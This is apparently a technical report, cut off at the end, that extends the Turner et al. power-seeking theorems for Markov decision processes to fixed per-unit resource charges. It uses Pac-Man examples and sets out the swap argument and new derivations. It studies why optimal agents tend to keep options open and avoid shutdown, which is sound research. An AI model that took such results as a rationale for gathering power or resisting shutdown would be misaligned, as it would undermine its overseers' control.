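# Per-unit resource charges in power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes

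## What the power-seeking theorems say without a charge

A power-seeking theorem gives conditions on the environment under which, for most of the rewards an agent might be maximising, the best course of action keeps options open, for example by staying alive or heading for the region with more places to end up. A per-unit resource charge subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every unit of fuel, computing time or money that an action uses. The published theorems contain no such charge, and whether they still hold with one depends on how their proofs work without it.

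The theorems grew out of an informal dispute. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had hypothesized that highly intelligent agents would tend to gain power because it is useful for nearly any goal. Others, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that this worry attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked for how many reward functions the power-seeking action is the best one in a given environment, a question that can be answered by proof without assuming anything about instincts.

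### Markov decision processes

The power-seeking theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model choice over time. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man starts beside a ghost. If he goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. All three outcomes are terminal states, which means that the agent stays there whatever it does next. For the calculations, we add a one-step corridor on the right, leading to the apple or the cherry. The MDP then has five states: start, corridor, death,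 apple and cherry.

A policy assigns an action to every state. Here the agent has only three distinct courses of action. It can go left and die, go right and then to the apple, or go right and then to the cherry. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms, and comparing policies requires a reward.

Turner and colleagues use state-based reward, in which a reward function R assigns a number to each state and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. If R(apple) = 5, Pac-Man collects 5 per step at the apple, regardless of which action brought him there.

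Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step from now and 8.1 if it comes in two. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

It is convenient to separate where the agent goes from what it earns there. The visit distribution of a policy, written f(γ), is a list with one entry per state, and each entry is the discounted time the policy spends in that state. At γ = 0.9 the policy that goes left spends 1 unit of time at the start and 9 units dead. The policy that takes the apple spends 1 unit at the start, 0.9 in the corridor and 8.1 at the apple. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of a policy is then a simple product, state by state, of time and reward:

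V = f(γ) · r

where r is the reward function written as a list in the same order. Give death a reward of 10, the apple 5 and every other state 0. Going left is worth 9 × 10 = 90, taking the apple is worth 8.1 × 5 = 40.5, and the optimal policy walks into the ghost.

Choosing a policy now amounts to choosing one vector from a set. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions available from state s, their formal version of the agent's options. A visit distribution is dominated if no reward function makes it uniquely best. For example, if an agent can stop on either of two neighbouring squares, going back and forth between them is never strictly better than stopping on the better one, so the visit distribution for going back and forth is dominated. N(s) here denotes the set of non-dominated members of F(s).

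The last ingredient is average reward, which is what matters to an agent as γ approaches 1. Multiply a visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ go to 1, and the result is the share of its time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. An agent that shuttles between two squares for ever has an RSD with one half on each. For Pac-Man the start and the corridor drop out, since he passes through them once, and each RSD puts its whole weight on a single terminal state. Writing e(x) for the list with 1 at state x and 0 elsewhere,

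RSD(start) = { e(death), e(apple), e(cherry) }.

His average reward is just the reward of the place where he ends up, which Turner and Tadepalli call its utility.

### The count in Pac-Man

Take three utilities, 10, 5 and 0, and hand them out to the three outcomes in every possible way. There are six ways.

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | left |
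| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry | right |

Survival is optimal in four of the six cases because two of the three places where the reward of 10 can go are to the right. This majority doesn't depend on anything particular to apples or cherries, or on Pac-Man fearing death.

Any three different utilities, not just 10, 5 and 0, give the same four-to-two count. The theorems generalise this count to larger environments, to options more complicated than a single resting place, and to any reward function. This generalisation requires three definitions.

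### Orbits, copies and "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in some order. The six rows of the table are one orbit if we permute only the terminal states. In general, the permutations range over every state in the MDP, so an orbit can have as many members as there are orderings of the states. It has fewer when some rewards are equal; for example, utilities of 10, 0 and 0 have an orbit of three.

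Probability distributions over reward functions also have orbits. Applying the same permutation of states to every reward function the distribution might produce, while keeping the probabilities, gives a member of the orbit. A distribution can represent an observer's guess about what the agent is after, or certainty if all its weight is on one reward function. If the distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same source, permuting the states doesn't change it, so its orbit has one member.

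"Most" is a comparison inside each orbit. Turner and colleagues describe it as a vote. Let g and h be two quantities that depend on the distribution 𝒟, for example the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is. Then

g ≥most h

means that in every orbit, the members with g > h are at least as many as the members with g < h. Members with g = h abstain. For utilities 10, 5 and 0 the vote is four to two for going right. For utilities 10, 10 and 0 the orbit has three members. In two of them death ties with a fruit for the best place, so both moves are optimal and there is no vote, and the remaining one goes to survival.

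This definition of "most" allows ties. If the cherry were removed from the game, death and the apple would each be optimal for equally many reward functions in every orbit, and "most" would hold in both directions. Turner and colleagues therefore add to each theorem a further condition under which the reverse relation fails, so that the larger set has a strict majority in at least one orbit. The claim is also stronger than it sounds, because the majority holds in each orbit separately, whatever reward function one starts from. Someone may be certain that the agent is rewarded for death alone, and death is optimal for that reward function, but the permuted variants that favor the larger set still outnumber it.

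The third definition gives a condition for one set of options to be at least as rich as another. A set X contains a copy of a set X′ if some relabelling of states φ turns every member of X′ into a member of X. The relabelling must be an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original labels, so it can only swap states in pairs or leave them alone. In Pac-Man, the set { e(apple), e(cherry) } contains a copy of { e(death) } because swapping death with the apple turns e(death) into e(apple). The reverse is impossible because a relabelling keeps e(apple) and e(cherry) distinct, and { e(death) } has only one member.

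### Three theorems

The published results differ in what they compare and in how much symmetry they demand.

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues compares two states by their POWER, which is roughly the best reward an agent can secure from a state onward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. If F(s) contains a copy of N(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1,

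where "most" ranges over distributions with bounded rewards. If N(s) also has a member outside the copy of N(s′), the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose Pac-Man can stand still in the corridor. From death he has one option, to remain there. From the corridor he can remain, go to the apple or go to the cherry. Exchanging the labels "death" and "corridor" turns his only option when dead into one of his three options when alive, so for most distributions the corridor has at least as much POWER, and the fruit supplies the surplus that makes the relation one-way.

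Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions of policies that take action a at state s, and suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Two conclusions follow, each with a condition of its own. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads for most distributions to at least as much expected POWER as a′. And if the states that lie beyond a and a′ are reachable from s only by taking one of these two actions there, or an action with identical effects, then

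P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal at s) for every γ from 0 to 1.

The reverse relations fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if taking a opens some non-dominated option beyond the copy. The two conclusions need separate statements because, in other environments, one can hold without the other. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only one third.

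Proposition 6.9 requires an exact symmetry, including in timing, which the five-state Pac-Man lacks. Suppose death has a reward of 10, the apple 9.5 and everything else 0. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 90 and taking the apple is worth 76.95. If the two rewards are exchanged, going left is worth 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 and taking the apple is worth 8.1 × 10 = 81, so going left is still better. Death comes one step sooner than the apple, and at this discount rate that outweighs the half-point difference in reward. Adding a corridor of the same length on the left restores the symmetry, because one can then exchange the two corridors with each other and death with the apple.

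Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by looking only at average reward, where the length of the journey does not count. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state visited in D or D′ is also visited by any other non-dominated RSD available from s. Then

P(some member of D is average-optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is average-optimal).

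The reverse fails if D has a non-dominated member outside the copy of D′. With D = { e(apple), e(cherry) } and D′ = { e(death) }, there are no other RSDs to interfere and e(cherry) lies outside the copy, so both parts of the theorem hold with or without the corridor.

A corollary is that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given state where the agent could stay forever, provided the agent could also settle elsewhere. In the full game, as Turner and colleagues set it up, being killed by a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while moving in other directions gives access to thousands of RSDs. None of those RSDs can be reached after death, so the corollary implies that the agent's next move is away from the ghost for most reward functions. A result about where an agent ends up doesn't always determine its next move, because the agent may pass through a state where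 it would never settle.

Turner and colleagues expect Theorem 6.13 to apply widely because researchers tend to train agents in regular environments. A robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has RSDs that fall into three matching groups, one per room. But irregular randomness in the transitions can keep the groups from matching.

### The swap argument

All three results use the same argument, which pairs each reward function that favors the smaller set with another that favors the larger set.

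Let D′ be the smaller set of options, D the larger, and φ the relabelling that maps D′ into D. Write M(X, r) for the highest value of any option in X under the reward function r. The argument uses three facts.

- Relabelling the options and the rewards together changes no value: M(φ·X, φ·r) = M(X, r).
- Applying φ twice changes nothing at all.
- The copy φ·D′ lies inside D, so D does at least as well as the copy under any rewards.

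Now take a reward function r under which the smaller set is strictly better, M(D′, r) > M(D, r), and permute it. The three facts give a chain:

M(D, φ·r) ≥ M(φ·D′, φ·r) = M(D′, r) > M(D, r) ≥ M(φ·D′, r) = M(D′, φ·r).

The chain shows that the larger set is strictly better under φ·r. In the second row of the table, death is worth 10, the apple 0 and the cherry 5. Swapping the values of death and the apple gives the chain 10 ≥ 10 = 10 > 5 ≥ 0 = 0, and changes Pac-Man's best move from left to right.

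The relabelling maps different reward functions to different reward functions, so each one that favors D′ is paired with a different one that favors D. At least as many reward functions therefore favor D as favor D′. The same argument works for POWER, with averages over a distribution replacing single values.

This pairing guarantees only a tie or better. Pac-Man has a four-to-two majority because two relabellings, one swapping death with the apple and the other swapping death with the cherry, send each vote for death to two different votes for survival. Turner and colleagues left open whether several relabellings always enlarge the majority. Turner and Tadepalli proved that n relabellings give a majority of at least n to one when the permuted variants are all distinct.

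The side conditions in Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 prevent a third option from becoming optimal when two outcomes exchange rewards. Suppose Pac-Man could leave the apple and shuttle forever between it and a fourth square on which he cannot stop. Let death be worth 10, the apple 5, the cherry 0 and the fourth square 12. Shuttling averages 8.5, so death is optimal. If death and the apple exchange rewards, resting at the apple is worth 10, but shuttling averages 11 and becomes optimal instead. Shuttling benefits from the exchange because it visits the apple, which is one of the options under comparison. The requirement that other RSDs visit none of the same states rules this out, and the condition on routes in Proposition 6.9 has the same purpose.

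### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but do not prove it. Their count also gives every reward function in an orbit equal weight, although designers are more likely to write down some than others.

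The published work has no theorem about resources, only a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment. Their definitions don't represent resources explicitly, and they include no budget for the agent and no charge for moving. A state with more fuel matters only because of the other states it lets the agent reach.

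Suppose Pac-Man burns fuel on the way to the fruit but none by dying, and each unit takes a fixed amount c off his reward. If we exchange the utilities of death and the apple as before, the 10 moves from one to the other, but the fuel charge stays with the right-hand route. The swap argument relied on moving the whole reward along with the labels, which no longer happens. How many of the four utility assignments that favored survival still do depends on how large the total charge is compared with the gaps between the utilities.

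The definitions, the three theorems, the swap argument and the six-way count are all published. No published theorem appears to settle the fixed-charge case. The results below that include a charge are derived from the definitions of Turner and colleagues and of Turner and Tadepalli, with every step shown, and each is marked "worked out here".

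## How to write a resource charge into the decision process

Let r(s) be the task reward in state s, let u(s, a) be the number of units of the resource that action a consumes in that state, and let c be the charge per unit, measured in reward. An agent that takes action a in state s receives r(s) − c·u(s, a) for that step. The task reward differs between agents, but c and u are the same for all of them.

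### The value of a policy under a charge

Rewards and payments can be added up separately. The rewards come to f(γ)·r, as they did without a charge. For the payments, let κ be the expected discounted resource use of a policy. A policy π that always takes the same action in a given state has

κ = Σ f(s)·u(s, π(s)), summed over all states s,

and its charged value is

V = f·r − cκ (worked out here).

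Suppose each of Pac-Man's two moves towards the fruit uses one unit of fuel, while dying and resting use none. At γ = 0.9, either fruit policy has κ = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the charge is 2 per unit and the apple gives a reward of 5 per step, the value of going to the apple falls from 40.5 to 40.5 − 3.8 = 36.7. The value of going left does not change.

The uncharged value f·r is linear in the task reward r, so doubling r doubles the value of every policy. The charge adds a term that does not depend on r, so the charged value is no longer linear in r alone.

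The visit distribution also no longer fully describes an option. Suppose Pac-Man can enter the corridor in one step by either walking, which uses one unit of the resource, or sprinting, which uses three. The two policies spend the same time in every state, so Turner and colleagues would list them as one member of F(s). With a charge of c per unit, their values differ by 2c, so an option is now a pair (f, κ).

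Under average reward, the charged value is d·r − ck, where d is the recurrent state distribution and k is the long-run resource use per step. Pac-Man's two units of fuel don't affect this average because he burns them only once. This is one reason why charges on entry, on holding and on use behave differently.

### Four encodings

There are at least four ways to write the same payments into the model. A policy has the same discounted value under each method that can express the payments. The methods differ in which charges they can express and in what happens when someone permutes the rewards.

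| Encoding | How the charge enters | Effect on the states |
|---|---|---|
| Price on state-action pairs | r(s) − c·u(s, a) | none |
| Price on the state arrived in | r(s) − (c/γ)·u(s) | none, if every way into a state costs the same |
| Inserted spending state | −(c/√γ)·u(s, a) in the new state | one new state per state-action pair |
| Extra coordinate | (f, κ)·(r, −c) | none |

The most direct way to write in a resource charge is to put a price on state-action pairs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow the reward in an MDP to depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on earlier history. A per-unit price fits within that limit. *A Heuristic Search Algorithm for Solving First-Order MDPs* (2014) uses nearly this form, with a reward for each state and a separate cost for each action. Its equation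 for the optimal value places only the cost inside the maximisation over actions. The agent therefore collects the current state's reward whatever it does next, but it can avoid an action's cost by choosing a different action.

Under this encoding, a permutation can move the charge to a different action. Turner and Tadepalli permute state-action rewards when they analyze the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. For an agent that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, they show that in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions favor the other four actions as favor "down". Their permutations move the whole reward of an action. If that reward already includes a fuel charge for jumping, some of the permuted variants charge for climbing down instead. To keep the charge on jumping, one has to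 permute the task reward first and then subtract the charge.

Charging the agent for the state it enters keeps the reward a function of state alone, as the 2021 theorems require. The agent is then charged one step after it acts, so the rate per unit must rise from c to c/γ to keep the same discounted value. If entering s takes u(s) units, the charged value is f·(r − (c/γ)u), up to a constant that depends on the starting state but not on the policy. The charge therefore subtracts a fixed vector from the reward vector.

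This encoding fails when two transitions into the same state use different amounts of the resource, and staying in a state counts as a transition into it. Pac-Man travels to the apple once, but the apple is a terminal state, so he re-enters it at every later step and a charge on the apple applies each time. Splitting the state solves this. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) pairs each state with the last reward the agent received, so that reward depends only on the enlarged state. Similarly, the apple can become two states, "apple, one unit just burned" and "apple, nothing burned", with the charge only on the first.

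A charge on an action can be moved into a separate spending state, inserted between the action and the next state. This is a case of converting action-based rewards into state-based ones, a standard exercise. The version in aimacode's *Exercise 17.6* requires optimal policies in the two models to correspond exactly. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, does the conversion by splitting each transition into two half-steps with a "fictitious state" between them. The discount factor γ is replaced with √γ, so the two half-steps together still discount by γ. The agent incurs the charge in the fictitious state, half a step late, so a charge of c must become c/√γ. At γ = 0.81, the discount per half-step is 0.9, and a charge of 2 becomes 2.22.

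Transitions without a charge also need a fictitious state. If only the routes to the fruit had fictitious states, those routes would take longer than the route to death, and the delay as well as the charge would lower the value of going to the fruit.

The charges on the spending states must also stay fixed when the task reward changes. Turner and Tadepalli's definitions allow this because their set of allowed parameters need not be closed under permutation, and they count only the variants of a reward function that lie inside that set. We can therefore allow only reward functions with the correct charges on the spending states. However, their theorem requires that the permutations used in the proof never take an allowed reward function out of the set.

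The extra coordinate leaves the states alone and lengthens the description of each option instead. At γ = 0.9, with entries for the start, the corridor, death, the apple, the cherry and fuel, Pac-Man's options are

- going left: (1, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0)
- taking the apple: (1, 0.9, 0, 8.1, 0, 1.9)
- taking the cherry: (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 8.1, 1.9)

With −c added to the list of rewards as a sixth entry, the charged value is again a dot product of two lists, so it is linear in the longer list (r, −c), although not in r. Turner and Tadepalli mostly describe outcomes as vectors of length one with no negative entries. The vectors here don't fit that description, but they note that their results hold for arbitrary vectors.

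"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also gives an example in which the permuted coordinates are not states. In one of its rewards for Montezuma's Revenge, the agent receives a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds at the end of an episode, and the permutations rearrange these four amounts. Fuel burned would be a fifth feature, with a weight of −c that the permutations must leave fixed. This form is the most convenient for proofs because it works for any u(s, a) and separates the fixed weight from the permuted ones.

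### Recording total spending

A fixed price per unit does not require the agent to remember what it has spent, but a hard budget or a price that rises after the hundredth unit does. Since Markov reward cannot depend on history, the running total must then be part of the state. Adding it changes the state graph and the symmetries on which the theorems depend. For example, a robot that burns a unit each step to hover in place no longer returns to the same state, but goes from "hovering, 3 units spent" to "hovering, 4 units spent". Unless the total has a cap, the number of states is infinite.

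Alexander Turner discusses an extreme version of this in the post *MDPs are not subjective*. A critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and every state has equal POWER. The critic concluded that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Turner replies that the modeller can't choose freely, because the way a system encodes its observations and actions determines which MDP it faces. On this view, a spending total belongs in the state if the agent observes it, as with a fuel gauge. Adding one just for bookkeeping would change the answer even though the agent had not changed.

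### Only the ratio of charge to reward matters

Without a charge, the units of reward are arbitrary. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. With a charge, only the second half of this survives. Adding β to every reward still adds β/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, because the entries of every visit distribution have the same sum. But multiplying the task reward by a positive number α gives

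f·(αr) − cκ = α(f·r − (c/α)κ) (worked out here).

Doubling the rewards therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving the charge.

This can change the optimal policy. Suppose death gives a reward of 4 per step, the apple 5 and everything else 0, with γ = 0.9 and a fuel charge of 3 per unit. Going left to death is worth 36, and the apple is worth 40.5 − 5.7 = 34.8 after the fuel charge, so Pac-Man should go left. If the rewards double and the fuel charge stays at 3 per unit, going left is worth 72 and the apple is worth 81 − 5.7 = 75.3, so he should stay alive and go for the apple. Without the charge, the apple is the better choice in both cases.

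Whether a charge of 0.1 is large therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are. Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with a charge of 0.1 give the same choices as rewards drawn between 0 and 10 with a charge of 1, or between 3 and 13 with a charge of 1. Rescaling an orbit's utilities can also change its vote if the charge stays the same. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 produce the same vote as utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 when there is no charge, but may produce a different one at the same positive charge.

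This depends on subtracting a fixed charge per unit of resource. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) also considers actions that consume time, energy or money, but it divides a policy's expected reward by its expected cost, so doubling all rewards doubles every ratio and doesn't change how the policies rank. If all policies have positive expected cost, maximizing this ratio is equivalent to subtracting a charge of ρ per unit, where ρ is the best achievable ratio. Expected reward minus ρ times expected cost is then zero for the best policy and at most zero for the others. But ρ doubles when the rewards double (worked out here), while a fixed charge stays the same.

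### Dominated policies can become optimal

Turner and colleagues simplify their analysis by ignoring dominated visit distributions, for instance in Proposition 6.6. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the same restriction in its account of the theorems.

Without a charge, this shortcut is safe. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, the best non-dominated option is as good as the best option overall. If several options tie for best, a small change to the rewards will almost always make one of them uniquely best. That option is therefore non-dominated, and it was already among the best under the original rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest that the result could also speed up calculating optimal values for many reward functions in the same environment.

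With a fixed charge the shortcut fails. Take two states, A and B. In each of them the agent can stay, which uses one unit of the resource, or move to the other state, which is free. One might picture a machine that has to burn fuel to hold its position against a current that otherwise carries it back and forth. Under average reward the agent has three long-run options:

- stay at A, worth r(A) − c
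- stay at B, worth r(B) − c
- alternate, worth (r(A) + r(B))/2

If c = 0, alternating is dominated and the shortcut discards it. With a positive charge, alternating falls short of the better state's reward by half the difference between the two rewards, whereas staying falls short by c. Alternating is strictly best when

|r(A) − r(B)| < 2c (worked out here).

If the two rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they differ by less than t with probability 1 − (1 − t)². When c = 0.1, t is 0.2 and the probability is 0.36, so discarding alternating would give the wrong policy in more than a third of cases. The probability rises to 0.75 at c = 0.25 and reaches 1 at c = 0.5. If the rewards range from 0 to 10 and the charge stays at 0.1, it drops to about 0.04.

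Discounting barely changes the result. Comparing alternating with both staying and moving once then staying gives a threshold of c(1 + γ)/γ instead of 2c. At γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.211 and alternating is best with probability 0.38 (calculated for this report).

Without the resource coordinate, the three options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Alternating is the midpoint of the segment between the other two, so it can't be the unique best option, because a linear function on a segment is never highest only at the midpoint. Adding resource use as a third coordinate changes the options to (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (½, ½, 0). These are the corners of a triangle, and any corner can be the unique best.

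Testing for domination after subtracting the charge repairs the shortcut. For a given c > 0, this test discards an option (f, κ) only if no r makes f·r − cκ uniquely highest. The tie-breaking proof then still works. Two different options that tie must have different visit distributions, because if they shared the same f, the one with the smaller κ would have the higher value. A small change to r can therefore separate them (worked out here).

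If rewards can be arbitrarily large, the repaired list keeps every option on the original list and can include options that the 2021 analysis leaves out (worked out here). In this example, the charge adds alternating for every positive c. No option is lost because one that is uniquely best at a given γ without a charge has a higher value than the others by some margin, and multiplying the rewards by a large enough number makes that margin bigger than any difference in charges. When several policies share that option's visit distribution, the one charged least stays on the list. If rewards have a fixed range, a high enough charge can remove options as well. With rewards between 0 and 1 and c above 0.5, staying at A or B is never optimal.

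## Which assumptions a fixed charge breaks

The main 2021 power-seeking theorems assume a symmetry in the environment, where one set of options contains a copy of another, and they allow the distribution of rewards to have any shape. They don't require every state's reward to follow the same distribution. If they did, a fixed charge would break them, because charged states would earn less on average than free ones. Some accounts suggest that the theorems do have this requirement. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, first quotes the 2021 result correctly, as one about symmetries in the environment, but then summarises it as covering "optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions".

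The description does fit earlier work. According to the post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, the first theorems covered only rewards that were continuous, bounded, and independent and identically distributed (IID) across states. They also required a deterministic environment and an agent that doesn't discount the future. The post originally included proof sketches for other distributions, but its author removed them because the real theorems seemed different.

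In the published version, Turner and colleagues prove their optimality results for every probability distribution over reward functions, comparing each distribution only with its own permutations. A fixed charge causes problems when the distributions are permuted.

### Permuting the charge or holding it still

The theorems still hold with a charge on states, because they hold for every list of state rewards. But permuting the charged reward also moves the charge, as it does with the charge for jumping in Montezuma's Revenge.

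Suppose Pac-Man burns one unit of fuel for each step he rests at a fruit and none when he is dead, and each unit reduces his reward by 6. Charges on the way to a fruit don't affect the average reward. If the task rewards are 10 for death, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, the charged rewards are 10, −1 and −6. The table compares two ways of forming the other five cases. Each triple lists death, apple and cherry in that order.

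| Task reward | Permute first, then charge | Best move | Charge first, then permute | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 10, −1, −6 | left | 10, −1, −6 | left |
| 10, 0, 5 | 10, −6, −1 | left | 10, −6, −1 | left |
| 5, 10, 0 | 5, 4, −6 | left | −1, 10, −6 | right |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0, 4, −1 | right | −6, 10, −1 | right |
| 5, 0, 10 | 5, −6, 4 | left | −1, −6, 10 | right |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0, −1, 4 | right | −6, −1, 10 | right |

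Survival wins four to two if the charge moves with the reward, as the theorems guarantee, but loses two to four if the charge stays on the fruit (worked out here). The third row shows why. Exchanging the charged rewards of death and the apple gives the rewards of an agent that is charged for fuel while dead but not for eating the apple, and no agent in this game is charged that way.

In general, let u be the list of resource use by state and φ a relabelling of states. The two methods give

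- charge first, then permute: φ·(r − cu) = φ·r − c(φ·u)
- permute first, then charge: φ·r − cu

They agree for a positive charge only if φ·u = u, meaning φ only exchanges states with the same resource use (worked out here).

Considering all reward functions at once does not avoid the problem. If task rewards can be any real numbers, subtracting a fixed list of charges from every reward function gives the same set of reward functions. The charge changes only how they are grouped. The theorems put (10, −1, −6) in the same orbit as (−1, 10, −6), whereas a fixed charge puts it with (5, 4, −6). A majority within each orbit therefore does not imply a majority within each group formed by the charge. If task rewards have a limited range, some permutations of a charged reward also fall outside the set of possible rewards. Closure under permutation matters for the definition of retargetability that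 *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) adapts to state rewards.

The appropriate grouping depends on what the observer doesn't know. Turner and colleagues motivate their distributions with a system deployed in a known environment, where the exact reward is uncertain, for instance because of bonuses added during training. The price of fuel and the amount each action burns would normally be known. An observer who asks whether agents with different goals would keep their options open at today's fuel price should therefore permute the goals and hold the price fixed. Moving the charge makes sense for a different question, such as what to expect when nobody yet knows which of several sites will be expensive to run, and the theorems apply to that question without modification.

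### What happens to independent, identically distributed rewards

When rewards are IID, the orbit of the reward distribution has only one member, so the published theorems imply a direct statement about probability (Lemma B.3 of Turner and colleagues). If g ≥most h, then g ≥ h for at least half the members of each orbit, so it must hold for the only member of this one. If each resting place in Pac-Man has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, survival is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as death, and the actual probability that survival is optimal is two thirds.

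If resting at either fruit incurs a charge of 0.5 per step, each fruit's net reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5, while death's reward still lies between 0 and 1. Rewards are still independent across states but no longer identically distributed, so Lemma B.3 doesn't apply. If we permute only the three resting places, the charged distribution's orbit has three members, one for each choice of the uncharged place.

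| Free resting place | Probability that survival is optimal |
|---|---|
| Death | 5/24, about 0.21 |
| Apple | 43/48, about 0.90 |
| Cherry | 43/48, about 0.90 |

The members that favor survival outnumber the others two to one, as the theorem requires (worked out here). But only the first member describes the actual game, and in it survival is optimal about a fifth of the time.

To derive the first figure, suppose death has reward x. Death beats both fruits if each of their task rewards is below x + 0.5, which has probability (x + 0.5)² for x up to 0.5 and probability 1 for larger x. Averaging over x gives a 19/24 probability that death beats both fruits.

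If we keep the charge out of the distribution, the task rewards are still IID, so permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution. Any majority result for a fixed charge would therefore give a direct comparison of probabilities again. We still need to find out when such a result holds.

### When no copy costs more than its original

The tendency survives with a fixed charge if every copied option costs no more than its original. As before, D′ is the smaller set of options, D the larger and φ the relabelling that copies D′ into D, and each option is a pair (f, κ) of visit distribution and resource use. The result needs two conditions:

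- Every option (f, κ) in D′ has a copy (φ·f, κ′) in D with κ′ ≤ κ.
- All options outside D and D′ visit only states that φ leaves in place.

Then, for every distribution of task rewards and with the charge held fixed,

P(some member of D is optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is optimal) (worked out here).

The proof adapts the swap argument. Let W(X, r) be the highest charged value of any option in X when the task reward is r. If we permute the task reward, the copy of an option earns exactly what the original earned and pays no more:

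(φ·f)·(φ·r) − cκ′ = f·r − cκ′ ≥ f·r − cκ.

This holds for every option in D′, so W(D, φ·r) ≥ W(D′, r). The same inequality holds if we start from φ·r, and since applying φ twice changes nothing, it becomes W(D, r) ≥ W(D′, φ·r). If the smaller set is strictly better under r, we can join the two:

W(D, φ·r) ≥ W(D′, r) > W(D, r) ≥ W(D′, φ·r).

The larger set, D, is therefore strictly better under φ·r. The options outside both sets keep their values, because φ moves no reward in the states they visit and their charges are fixed. If none of them was worth more than D′ before the swap, none is worth more than D after it. So φ pairs each task reward that favors D′ with a different one that favors D.

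For a distribution 𝒟 of task rewards, the same reasoning shows that whenever some member of D′ is optimal under r, some member of D is optimal under φ·r. D′ is therefore at most as likely to contain an optimal option under 𝒟 as D is under φ·𝒟. Replacing W with these probabilities gives the same chain, which Turner and colleagues use to prove the uncharged version in their Lemma E.28. If the task rewards are IID, φ·𝒟 and 𝒟 are the same distribution, so D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal option.

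The first condition applies only to the copies. Extra options in D can carry any charge, as can options outside both sets. Suppose death and resting at the apple carry no charge, while resting at the cherry carries a charge of 6 per step. The apple is then a copy of death with the same charge, so at least as many assignments of the task rewards favor survival as favor death. With task rewards of 10, 5 and 0, three assignments favor each.

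To keep the original two-to-one majority, neither fruit can have a higher charge than death. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one majority still holds if D contains n copies of D′, none with a higher charge than D′, and each swap leaves the states of the other copies fixed (worked out here). Each reward that favors D′ then gives n permuted rewards that favor D. No reward appears twice, because swapping D′ with a copy makes that copy strictly better than all the others, so different swaps can't produce the same reward.

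Without a charge, a set of visit distributions that contains a copy does so at every discount rate γ. With a charge, the copy's discounted resource use must also be compared with the original's, and the result can change with γ because it depends on when the agent uses the resource. Suppose the original uses 1 unit in the first step and its copy uses 1.05 units in the second. The copy's discounted use is 0.945 units at γ = 0.9, which is less than the original's, but about 1.04 units at γ = 0.99, which is more. The conclusion "for every γ" therefore becomes "for every γ at which no copy has higher discounted use than its original". If the copy never uses more than the original at any step, this includes every γ below 1.

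The condition holds when a robot chooses between a wing of a building with one room and a wing with three, if all the rooms are equally far away and take the same resources to occupy. It usually fails when the choice is between staying on and being shut down, because a running machine burns fuel at every step and one that is off burns little or none.

### When copies cost more

Suppose every option in the larger set D is charged δ more per step than every option in the smaller set D′. The per-step value of a discounted total is that total multiplied by 1 − γ, so a constant reward of 5 has value 5 at any discount rate. Let M(X, r) be the highest uncharged value per step of any option in X. Any charge common to both sets cancels out, so the comparison after the charge is between M(D, r) − δ and M(D′, r).

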